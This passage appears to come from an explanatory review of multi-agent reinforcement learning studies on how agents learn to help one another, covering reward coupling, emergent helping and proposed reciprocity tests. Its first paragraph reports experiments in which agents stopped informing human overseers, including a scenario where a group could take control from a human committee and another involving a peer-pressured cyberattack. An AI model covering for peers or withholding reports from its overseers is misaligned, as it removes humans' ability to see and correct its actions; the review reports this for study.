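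Agents that helped their teammates also did not reliably keep people informed. Zarov and colleagues tested the agents in three scenarios with human oversight. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two scenarios their reports to human overseers fell and stayed low. In one, a group of agents could take control away from a human committee. Every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, compared with at most 7 percent of runs from step 100 on. In the other, peers pressed an agent to join a cyberattack, and reports fell from 77 percent of runs to none. In the third scenario, which involved a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. The researchers suggest that reports may have declined because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation.

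### What is built in and what the agents learn

Yoshida and Man built the partner's welfare into the reward, so the agents' motive to care was not emergent, but their helping behavior was. The coupling weight was set to 0.5, and training could not change it. The weight does not specify how to help, so the agents had to learn to fetch food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. With the same weight, they learned to give food constantly when they could not see the partner's need and more selectively when they could.

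Agents on the supply chain came to help each other without a built-in motive to help. Their own supply was reason enough to make repairs, so the result doesn't show that they developed such a motive.

The agents with random social preferences are a mixed case. Their designer gave them a share in each other's rewards during training, but did not reward them for returning help or withholding it from defectors. They learned to do both and kept doing so after the shared rewards were removed.

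The motive itself would emerge only if some process changed what agents find rewarding. One could give the agents in Yoshida and Man's field different coupling weights and repeatedly copy those that survive longest. One agent would have to be able to outlive the other, since both agents' episodes currently end together. In the food-sharing world with the passive Partner, a positive weight would only leave the Possessor with less food. In the field, it could spread if agents often needed rescue and were more likely to survive when their partners did.

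The field would also be a good place to test whether coupled agents reciprocate, because both agents can give and receive help. Experimenters could replace one trained agent with another that feeds itself but never its partner. If need alone drives the remaining agent's help, it should keep rescuing the newcomer after each accident, even after the newcomer has ignored it when it needed help, whereas an agent that had learned to reciprocate should stop.
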